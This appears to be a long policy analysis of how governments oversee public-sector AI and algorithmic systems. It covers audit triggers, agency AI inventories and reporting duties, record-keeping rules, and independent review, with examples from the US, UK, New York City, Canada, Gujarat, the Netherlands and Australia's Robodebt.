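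False alarms can also come from the metric itself. More than half of the Nunn-McCurdy breaches from 2007 to 2015 occurred during production, partly because the Pentagon had chosen to buy fewer units. Buying fewer units spreads the development cost over fewer weapons, so each one costs more even without mismanagement. The fraud metric has a similar flaw. If the number of real fraudsters fell by half, the same 290 wrongful refusals would make up 45% of all refusals instead of 29%, although the tool would be harming no more people. Reviewers should therefore look at the number of wrongful refusals as well as the percentage when they investigate the cause.

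It also helps if the immediate step does little harm when the alarm is false. The agency would pay some people sooner and lose some money to fraud, but caseworkers could still use the score to decide which files to open first. Switching everything off at once would delay payments to thousands of honest applicants, and officials would soon look for ways to avoid setting off the trigger.

### Gaming the trigger

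Some officials will still look for ways around it. The easiest is to stop measuring, which is why a missing result counts as a failure. The agency could also leave flagged applications undecided instead of refusing them, much as the Indonesian officials shifted from missing funds to jobs for relatives. This would lower the error rate while honest people waited for their money. The metric could prevent this by counting any flagged application still unpaid after 30 days as a refusal.

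Weapons programs revised their cost estimates to avoid a breach, and an agency could similarly ask for a looser threshold just before it expected to fail. The original threshold should therefore stay in force as long as the tool is in use. A new version or a new name should not reset the 60 days either, or the vendor could release an update on day 59. When an update fixes the problem, the agency can show this by passing the test.

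The agency should not choose which files the reviewers see. If the sample comes from the agency's payment records instead of the tool's log, staff cannot protect the tool by leaving cases out of the log.

Reclassification would be harder to prevent. If the trigger covered only high-impact systems, the program's manager could avoid an audit by downgrading the tool's classification, so the trigger should still apply for a year after a downgrade. If the score had stopped influencing refusals, the tool should pass the audit easily.

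## Duties to report and publish

An audit trigger can only start a check on a system that someone outside the program office knows about. Governments mostly rely on agencies to supply that knowledge by reporting their AI uses and publishing the reports. Publication doesn't switch anything off, so four things have to happen before it makes a stop rule bind:

1. The agency records the system and the state of its safeguards.
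2. Someone with the power to act reads the record.
3. The reader notices what is missing.
4. The reader acts, and the agency or an official faces a consequence.

In the earlier model of the manager who runs the fraud tool, these steps determine p, the probability of detection. If each step has a 70% chance of following the one before, p is about 24% (0.7⁴), and the manager would stop only if p exceeded 25%. Making any one step certain would raise p to about 34%.

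The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how each step can fail. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law required yearly public inventories of AI uses, but the agency didn't publish its first until March 2026, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. From 2021 to 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report because they hadn't asked anyone outside the chief information officer's office. But the agency was using at least one reportable tool at the time, a machine-learning system to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials later couldn't explain why, because the responsible staff had left without documenting their decisions.

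The inventory SBA finally published omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. SBA's inspector general criticized the omission in September 2026 and considered the pilot high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA managers disagreed that it was high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Outsiders could find a hint of the pilot in federal contracting documents, which described a $300,000 deal with Palantir as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp".

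The consequences were mild. The inspector general made six recommendations, none of them to pause the pilot, and SBA accepted them all. FedScoop reported that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on SBA's AI use after GAO's report in May. The bill would require SBA, which had already failed to file one report, to send Congress another each year.

### What agencies had to report for 2025

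OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their AI inventories and until January 28, 2026 to publish them as spreadsheets. Agencies had to include AI at every stage from development to retirement, even if a vendor had built it or embedded it in other software. When unsure, they were supposed to include it.

The form has 23 general fields, including the system's purpose, outputs, vendor, start date, security authorization and use of personal data. Another nine fields cover safeguards, but agencies have to fill them in only for uses that are high-impact and fully deployed. If the benefits agency calls its fraud tool a pilot, it can leave all nine blank without breaking the reporting instructions.

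Most of the safeguard fields are multiple choice. The agency states whether it has completed an impact assessment, but there is no field for the completion date, the findings or the official who accepted the risk. A fraud tool with a 1% error rate and one with a 29% error rate could have identical entries.

OMB allowed agencies to report some uses in less detail, or not at all:

| Kind of AI use | What the agency reports | What the public can't see |
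|---|---|---|
| Twenty common purposes, such as drafting text or sorting email | One entry for the whole agency | Which offices use the tools, and on whose files |
| Basic and applied research | Nothing, unless the AI is meant for agency use or already influences decisions about individuals | Whether staff have started using a research tool in real cases |
| Uses too sensitive to publish | A full entry to OMB, and whatever details it can release to the public | Possibly the whole use |
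| National security systems and intelligence agencies | Nothing | The whole use |
| Uses with a waiver | A public summary and justification, or only totals if the use itself is secret | For secret uses, which safeguards the agency waived |

Consolidated entries make sense for tools that schedule meetings or unlock phones. A high-impact use needs its own entry even if the tool is on the common list, but the agency has to notice that the use is high-impact. Suppose caseworkers start pasting benefit applications into a general chatbot and relying on its summaries. The inventory might list only that the agency uses AI to summarize documents.

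OMB prohibits agencies from withholding an AI use to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment, and requires them to remove only the details they can't release. Readers can't check whether agencies comply because they don't see the withheld entries.

The form does have a separate label for uses that are on OMB's presumed high-impact list but that an agency decided were not high-impact, so readers can at least find these decisions and ask about them. FedScoop counted 110 such uses in the combined inventory.

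### Identifiers, retirements and empty reports

OMB requires a permanent identifier for each use but lets agencies delete it from the public version. Suppose the benefits agency lists a tool as "Fraud Score" and high-impact one year, then lists the same tool as "Payment Integrity Assistant" and not high-impact the next. Readers would need the identifier to see that the two entries were the same tool; otherwise, it would look as though the agency had shut down a risky tool and bought a safer one.

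Agencies must list a retired use once, in the next inventory, and can then drop it. About 9% of the entries for 2025 were retired uses. But agencies can also remove an old entry if the use no longer meets the criteria for inclusion, so a missing entry has several possible explanations. FedScoop noted, for example, that the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition software was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. The FBI may have stopped using the software, or the department may have renamed, withheld or forgotten the entry.

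A useful retirement record would state when and why the agency stopped using the system. Without the reason, nobody can tell whether the duty to discontinue has ever caused a shutdown. The updates agencies made around the April 2026 deadline had this problem.

Readers also need to see what an agency has changed. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* suggests that the Treasury either republish its inventory at regular intervals or provide a viewable edit history. An edit history would preserve answers that an agency later deletes, such as those ICE deleted about its license plate tool. OMB already publishes the combined inventory on GitHub, which keeps old versions of files, but agencies maintain their own copies elsewhere.

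An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice on its website. Without the notice, an agency that published nothing could have no AI, be late, or never have looked. Others can disprove the notice, and the official who has to make it has a reason to ask other offices first. California's first inventory wrongly reported no high-risk systems, but journalists could challenge that explicit denial, and the state later revised the inventory.

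OMB requires this notice only from agencies with no AI. An agency that lists 100 uses doesn't have to state that each of its bureaus has searched for more.

### GAO's audit of earlier inventories

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 provided comprehensive information on every use. Some of the others left out required information, such as the stage of development, and two included tools that they later decided weren't AI.

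GAO made 35 recommendations, including one to each of the 15 agencies with flawed inventories. It also told ten agencies to plan how to bring each AI application into line with the 2020 executive order's principles or retire it. Federal agencies therefore had an early version of the duty to discontinue well before OMB's 2024 memorandum.

By July 2025, agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the four concerned the flawed inventories or the ten plans. GAO's online list still shows all 25 recommendations about those inventories and plans as open, though its latest notes on them date from 2024.

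GAO published the omissions it found in agencies' inventories, but more than a year and a half later it could not confirm that any agency had fixed its inventory. Some inventories may have improved even though the recommendations remain open. Agencies have since published inventories under newer instructions, and GAO closes a recommendation only after it has seen evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, said it had updated its inventory but didn't give GAO a copy to review.

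A more recent audit found similar problems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its June 2025 inventory listed 126 active uses, and 62 entries had at least one quality problem, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development. One entry covered a model for selecting tax returns to audit, which three parts of the agency used for different purposes. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the goal was similar. GAO disagreed because the uses could differ in their risks and in whether they were high-impact.

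Other systems were missing from the inventory altogether. The IRS had left out AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials didn't know that the service involved AI. It had also left out several tools for building criminal cases. Readers can see when an entry has an empty field, but they can't tell from a public inventory that a whole system is missing. GAO found the missing systems by reviewing documents and interviewing officials, which few readers can do.

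The IRS could find more of them by searching its contracts. As of May 2025 it had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI, although an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. It had also bought contract management software with an AI search function and listed that software in its inventory.

### AI use that leaves no federal record

An auditor who finds a suspicious entry will want to know what the system did and how staff used it, but those details may no longer exist. Agencies must keep federal records until an approved schedule allows them to be destroyed. However, using an AI platform doesn't "in and of itself" create federal records, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent to agencies on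 August 21, 2026.

Whether something is a record depends largely on what the agency does with it. Prompts are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and either circulate them or use them for official purposes. Outputs are likely to be records if staff save them there and use them for official business. Research results that nobody uses, or notes kept only to refresh an employee's memory, probably aren't records.

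The guidance on logs is less helpful for oversight. A log of everything employees do in an AI system isn't a record merely because the system retains it, though it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. An agency may delete a non-record without an approved schedule, so the log could be gone before anyone has a reason to investigate.

A fraud score that a caseworker relies on to refuse benefits should count as a record, since reliance in decision-making is one of the listed factors. But an agency can destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. It might therefore argue that it can destroy the score once it has written the refusal letter. The counterargument is that, under the guidance, agencies should also protect the rights of affected people and make scrutiny by Congress possible. Each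 agency has the main responsibility for deciding.

The Archives had a practical reason to limit what agencies must keep, since preserving every abandoned query would cost money and create privacy risks. More than 3.4 million government users had access to AI through GSA's OneGov deals in May, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). The guidance leaves AI governance to other rules, so OMB could require agencies to keep the logs of high-impact systems for as long as people can appeal. The guidance treats procurement documents as records, which helps auditors compare an inventory with what the agency bought.

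### The UK's transparency standard

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. The government launched it in 2021 as a voluntary scheme and announced in February 2024 that it would become mandatory for central government departments, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The standard imposes only a duty to disclose and does not require a department to switch off an unreported tool.

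Publication was slow at first. In March 2024, the repository held seven records, and only eight of the 32 bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied, Computer Weekly reported. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinizes government spending, found 33 records and complained that too few departments were reporting. It asked for an update within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

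Publication then sped up. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, a May 2025 post on the official Data in government blog, gives a total of 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated, unofficial compilation, lists 136 records from 73 public bodies.

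Making the standard mandatory probably helped, since most of the records came afterwards. The committee's criticism may also have helped, because the committee could point to a specific number and the government had to respond. The UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) page lists formal government responses in July and September 2025, followed by a letter from the responsible department in November.

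The government also committed to publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March that year, and it met this target. Fixing the list at a set date was a good idea because it allowed someone to count the missing records. But the commitment excluded the public bodies associated with departments, and it covered only tools that departments had identified, so a department that overlooked a tool could still meet the target.

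In March 2026 the government studied how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. But a record could reassure the public without helping anyone find a dangerous tool.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers and employment agencies that use a covered automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. Each organization decides privately whether it has to report. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

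In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used tools it did not cover. The city's rules cover a tool that scores candidates only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered and don't have to tell anyone when they decide it isn't. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders couldn't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law.

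This also gives employers a bad incentive. An employer whose audit shows that its tool selects far fewer women could stop using the tool, at some expense, or publish the embarrassing result. It could avoid both the expense and the publicity by deciding that managers don't weigh the score heavily enough for the law to apply.

The city's enforcement did little to resolve the ambiguity. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two from July 2023 to June 2025. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, staff failed to route 75% of them correctly.

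The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Although these were unproven, the large gap suggests that the department's review was not very thorough.

The city could fix much of this by requiring large employers to declare each year whether they use automated hiring tools and to explain why the law does not cover any tool they consider exempt. Failing to file a declaration would then be a violation in itself, and filing a false one would be much riskier than saying nothing.

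### Objections to reporting

Reporting takes time that agencies could spend on the safeguards. IRS officials suspended their quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, partly because each review meant meeting the people who ran the system. They reasonably preferred partial entries to none. But most of the important information should already exist if the agency has carried out the minimum practices. Copying the date of an impact assessment into a spreadsheet takes a minute. If there is no assessment, most of the time goes into doing one rather than reporting it. OMB could save agencies some time by dropping less important fields, such as the one for a use's topic area.

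The need for secrecy is a stronger objection for some systems. IRS criminal investigators worried that listing their tools would reveal information to people outside law enforcement, and a fraudster who knew which patterns a tool looked for could avoid them. GAO suggested a high-level entry in the main internal inventory and a separate, more detailed inventory for sensitive uses. Agencies could also publish the number of secret systems they have, as OMB requires for waivers on secret uses. For example, a report that an agency has six secret high-impact systems, two of them without impact assessments, wouldn't help a criminal evade them.

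The objection that reporting makes honest agencies look worse is harder to answer. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025. A spokesperson told FedScoop that actual use had seen no major change, and that NASA was now including research projects it hadn't previously reported. Anyone comparing only the totals would have thought that NASA had rapidly expanded its use of AI. An agency that left an app like Mobile Fortify off its inventory might also have avoided the criticism that followed when ICE admitted its safeguards were unfinished.

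More publicity would lead agencies to leave more systems out of their inventories unless the penalty for omitting a system were greater than the penalty for reporting one that falls short. An agency that reports a missing safeguard could get a short, fixed period to complete it, while an agency would have to stop using any system that auditors find outside the inventory immediately, unless stopping would endanger people. The manager of an unassessed tool would then have a reason to report it before someone else did.

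### Reports that expose non-compliance

The most useful report would let a reader with no technical knowledge identify a violation. These features would help:

| Feature | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| A signed report from every bureau, even if it has no AI | Bureaus that haven't looked |
| A permanent public identifier | Renamed and downgraded systems |
| A completion date for each safeguard, or the words "not done" | Systems running without safeguards |
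| A retirement date and reason | Whether the duty to discontinue led to any shutdowns |
| A public edit history | Deleted answers and late corrections |
| Totals for secret uses | Missing safeguards that the agency can't describe in detail |
| A yearly comparison with contracts, invoices and network logs | Systems that the agency never listed |

Comparing the agency's list of systems with its contracts and logs matters most, because the other features depend on a system being listed. Someone outside the program office should make the comparison and include free tools, which don't generate invoices.

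The dated safeguards are probably the next most important, and they take little work to report. If the fraud tool's entry read "in use since March 2024; impact assessment not done; no waiver", anyone could see that it had missed the April 2026 deadline without having to judge whether its monitoring was sufficient. OMB could filter the combined spreadsheet for every such entry and ask each agency head when the system would be turned off. Its 2025 instructions commit it only to working with agencies to review their submissions.

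## Independent review before and after deployment

A dated inventory entry can show that an agency never assessed its fraud-detection tool, but not whether a finished assessment is any good. The people who write the assessment often want the tool, so someone else has to check their work. How useful that check is depends on who picks the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, whether anyone publishes the findings, and whether a bad finding stops the system.

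A reviewer who works outside an agency can still depend on it. If a benefits agency's program office chooses a university professor as the reviewer, pays the fee and decides whether to offer more work next year, the professor has a reason to be lenient.

### The in-house reviewer under M-25-21

The in-house reviewer who reads each impact assessment under Vought's memorandum scores poorly on all five parts of independence.

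| Part | What M-25-21 provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The text doesn't say, so the agency can leave the choice to the program office | Weak |
| Who pays | The agency, as the reviewer's employer | Weak |
| What the reviewer may see | The impact assessment, with no stated right to the model, data or logs | Weak |
| Publication | The comments go into the assessment file and to the official who accepts the risk | None required |
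| Power to stop the system | The official can read the comments and go ahead | None |

The only firm condition is that the reviewer "has not been involved in the development". For a tool that a vendor built, this excludes almost nobody at the agency. The manager who chose the fraud tool and runs it every day could claim they didn't help develop it. OMB presumably didn't intend that, but an agency would have to read "development" broadly to exclude the manager.

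In-house reviewers still have some value because they know the program, already have security clearances and cost little. Having their comments on file also makes it harder for the official who accepted the risk to claim ignorance if the tool causes harm.

M-25-21 requires the agency to plan to reassess the tool after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Since the independent review is part of the assessment, an updated assessment should arguably get a new review, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly require one.

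### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on reviewer independence comes from a study of factory pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the regulator.

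The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

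The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
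4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system without telling the auditors in advance. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports under each system with the engineers' measurements.

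| Finding | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

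Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The way the state had organized the market therefore seems to have caused much of the dishonesty, and the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues ran their own survey of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

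The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants that were far over the limit cleaned up, while those slightly over it mostly didn't. This matches how the regulator punished them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

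Honest reviews therefore changed behavior mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. If an honest reviewer reported that the benefits agency's fraud tool wrongly refused 290 people a month, but the agency faced no consequences, the Gujarat results give little reason to expect the agency to change the tool.

Better auditing also didn't stop plants from avoiding audits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a typical year, even though the regulator could close them for it. Some had a legitimate reason, such as having changed products, but some evidence suggests that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file.

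### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. An agency that copied only the central fund, or only the rechecks, could get a much smaller improvement or none.

The parts probably depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency, even if some readings were rechecked. If nobody rechecked the readings, a randomly assigned auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the numbers. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it.

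There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors' pollution readings under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one. The timing suggests that the pay helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after engineers had rechecked another of their old-system clients, presumably because they realized they could be rechecked again.

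The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300, based on strong assumptions. They also warned that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for more than two years.

### Applying the experiment to AI

Governments could organize AI reviews the same way. Agencies would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign each reviewer at random from a qualified pool. For some systems, a second reviewer would repeat part of the work. A three-year cycle would mean about 148 federal reviews a year, and rechecking 20% of them would add about 30 partial reviews.

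Rechecking works best when two competent people should get the same answer, as when two engineers sample the same wastewater pipe. For the fraud tool, two reviewers could decide the same sample of refused applications without seeing the score, and a large difference in their error counts would need explaining. Judgments that human oversight is "suitable" or that a benefit justifies a risk are much harder to recheck. Honest reviewers will disagree about these, and paying them for agreement could teach them to write whatever they expect the next reviewer to write.

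Gujarat also had numerical limits for each pollutant. Without similar limits for AI, an agency could accept an honest report of a high error rate and change nothing. Random assignment also has a drawback for complicated systems, because each new reviewer has to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

### Canada's peer reviews

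Canada requires more outside review for riskier systems. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions about people and businesses. Before launch, a department completes a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment, which puts the system at one of four levels.

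| Level | Likely impact | Expert review before launch | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | High | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The fraud tool would probably be level III, because wrongly refusing someone benefits can cause harm that is hard to reverse. In that case, it would need an outside review and the signature of the department's most senior official. Under M-25-21, a manager in the program office could sign for the same tool.

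The directive also provides stronger access rights. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test every released version and to let outsiders audit the software. Reviewers can therefore examine a vendor's product after launch, though the directive requires expert review only before launch.

But the department picks the reviewer and can pay them. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends that any payment be fair and documented, and that it go to the reviewer's institution where possible. It also advises departments to choose an outside reviewer and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. A department that follows this advice can still choose a reviewer it expects to be lenient.

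Reviewers first check the department's answers to the questionnaire. If they find a discrepancy that requires an update, they should not continue until the department has dealt with it. This makes it harder for a department to understate a system's risk. But a department that scores its own system at level I doesn't need a reviewer, so the lowest scores, the ones most worth checking, don't get this check.

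A reviewer who finds "major issues" can't block the launch. The report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program "for consideration". Before launch, the department must publish the review or, if there are reasons not to release all of it, a summary it writes in consultation with the reviewer. An official who goes ahead despite a serious finding therefore risks embarrassment. Departments don't have to publish their response, although the guide encourages it.

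### How far Canadian departments complied

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, examined how the directive was working before the 2023 amendments. Departments had published only five impact assessments since the directive took effect in April 2019, some after the system was already in use. At the time, departments didn't have to publish peer reviews or complete them before launch.

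Bitar and colleagues thought the low number had several causes. The directive applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the requirement. The team in charge of the directive also had to review its text every six months, which left less time to help departments follow it. The secretariat could impose penalties, including financial ones for individuals, but hadn't disciplined anyone.

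By April 2024, the public register of impact assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The Logic's *Canadian government used AI in over 300 initiatives* reports that researchers had compiled a list of 303 uses of AI by federal bodies. Many of those uses, such as an analysis of the tax agency's own internal audit reports, probably didn't involve decisions about individuals, so the difference doesn't show that departments skipped 285 assessments.

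Some important systems are fully exempt from Canada's directive on automated decision-making. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive because of its founding law, and older systems are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

Compliance also seems to be concentrated in one department. Nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Either immigration automates far more decisions than other departments, or it takes the directive more seriously. It was difficult to tell which without a list of all the systems departments were running, and Canada published its first AI register only in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first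 register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

The counts cover impact assessments, so they can't show how many peer reviews took place or whether any reviewer changed a department's plans. Each system's level, from I to IV, determines whether it also needed review by an expert.

### Privacy reviews at two US departments

An in-house reviewer can have real influence if the agency gives that person enough authority. A 2002 US law requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled this requirement when both were considering travel documents with chips that a machine could read by radio.

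The State Department planned to put such a chip in passports. By January 2003, its staff had discussed the danger of "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip. Yet the department's assessment was two pages long, did not mention the radio technology and identified no privacy risks. The department did not request tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment.

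Homeland Security's process for a border program called US-VISIT was more successful. Bamberger and Mulligan looked to the department's structure and staff for an explanation. Congress had required the department to have a chief privacy officer, whose staff reviewed and approved privacy assessments, according to a GAO director's testimony (Koontz 2007, *Homeland Security*). The reviewers worked for the department, but privacy was their main job and their approval mattered.

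The difference went beyond one program. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the Senate that Homeland Security's assessments ran 25 to 35 pages, while most of the State Department's were one or two (CDT, 2008). A long assessment can still be bad, but two pages leave little room to analyze a national passport system.

The compliance statistics, however, made the State Department appear to take privacy more seriously than Homeland Security did. For 2006, the State Department reported complete or current assessments for 151% of the systems that needed them, an impossible figure that came from a difference in terminology. Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of its systems, the worst result among the agencies that Bamberger and Mulligan singled out. A demanding reviewer there may have slowed the work or refused to count weak assessments.

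But the 76% also means that Homeland Security's good process missed most of its systems. EPIC's *APA Comments* list Homeland Security among agencies that have repeatedly failed to carry out required privacy assessments, and ICE launched Mobile Fortify without a full assessment of its own. A comparison of two departments can't prove that the privacy office made the difference, and the office's later record suggests that its influence depended on who ran the department.

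Support from outside the department was weak. Under President Clinton, OMB had a chief counselor for privacy. The Bush administration left the post empty and gave the work to a policy analyst with little power to challenge agencies. Bamberger and Mulligan contrasted this with environmental impact statements, which many agencies also resisted at first. The statements began to influence decisions after a White House council issued increasingly detailed instructions and courts started enforcing the law.

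### Dutch audits of algorithms in use

Audit courts, which are auditors and not courts of law, are more independent than the reviewers described so far. The agency under review doesn't choose or pay them, they have legal rights to information, and they publish what they find. Two Dutch audit courts have examined algorithms that public bodies were already using.

The Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine government algorithms in May 2022. It checked each one against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, security and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. Problems with the other six included poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias, and the risk of unauthorized access. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias.

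The audit gave an outsider's judgment of named systems against the same standard, which the US inventories don't provide. It covered only nine selected algorithms, so the two-thirds that failed don't give a failure rate for the Dutch government as a whole. The court can make recommendations but can't order a ministry to switch a system off, so it relies on parliament and the press to follow up.

In 2021, Rotterdam suspended a model that ranked welfare recipients by their risk of receiving money they weren't entitled to. The city had been investigating recipients with high scores. Earlier that year, the Rotterdam Court of Audit had warned that the data behind the scores could produce biased results. It had also criticized the city for not checking whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they had replaced.

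The audit probably contributed to that decision, but Dutch officials had other reasons to worry at the time. The national government had resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A city facing less public anger could have accepted the same findings and kept using the model while improving it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an independent review can make things worse. Robodebt was an automated system, without machine learning, for recovering welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits.

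This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. The government would then demand repayment unless they could disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

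After a wave of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, reviewed the scheme. The April 2017 report criticized how the government communicated with people and recommended improvements. It did not conclude that averaging was unlawful, although government lawyers had raised serious doubts about its legality in 2014, before the scheme began.

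A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. It found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office and had not been open with it about the legal advice. Officials had also suggested wording for the ombudsman's report. Ministers and officials then cited the ombudsman's findings to defend the scheme. It kept using averaging until November 2019, by which time the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

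The ombudsman didn't depend on the welfare department for the job or the budget, and published the report. But the review was limited by what the office saw and by how far it pressed the question of legality. Once the report was out, critics could no longer say that nobody independent had examined the scheme, because the government could point to the report.

This is an extreme case of the danger Power describes in his account of auditing, that a check can reassure people without examining what matters. Two inexpensive rules would help. Reviewers should list the documents they asked for and didn't get, and state which questions they did not answer. If the reviewers had stated at the start of their report that they had not decided whether the scheme was lawful, the report would have been much harder to use in the scheme's defense.

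### Shortages, delay and capture

Good reviewers are scarce. Under Canada's guide, reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience. The guide also recommends a mix of technical and ethical expertise, which few people have on their own. Reviewers may need a security clearance too. If each US agency had to find its own reviewers, small agencies would probably have to take whoever was available.

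Sharing reviewers would make the shortage more manageable. If each review takes one person three weeks, a three-year cycle would need about ten full-time reviewers for the whole government, or twelve with the rechecks. Three weeks may be too little for a complicated medical system, and the number of high-impact uses will probably grow. But even three times as many people would be a small team by federal standards. Paying them enough to stay may be the harder problem.

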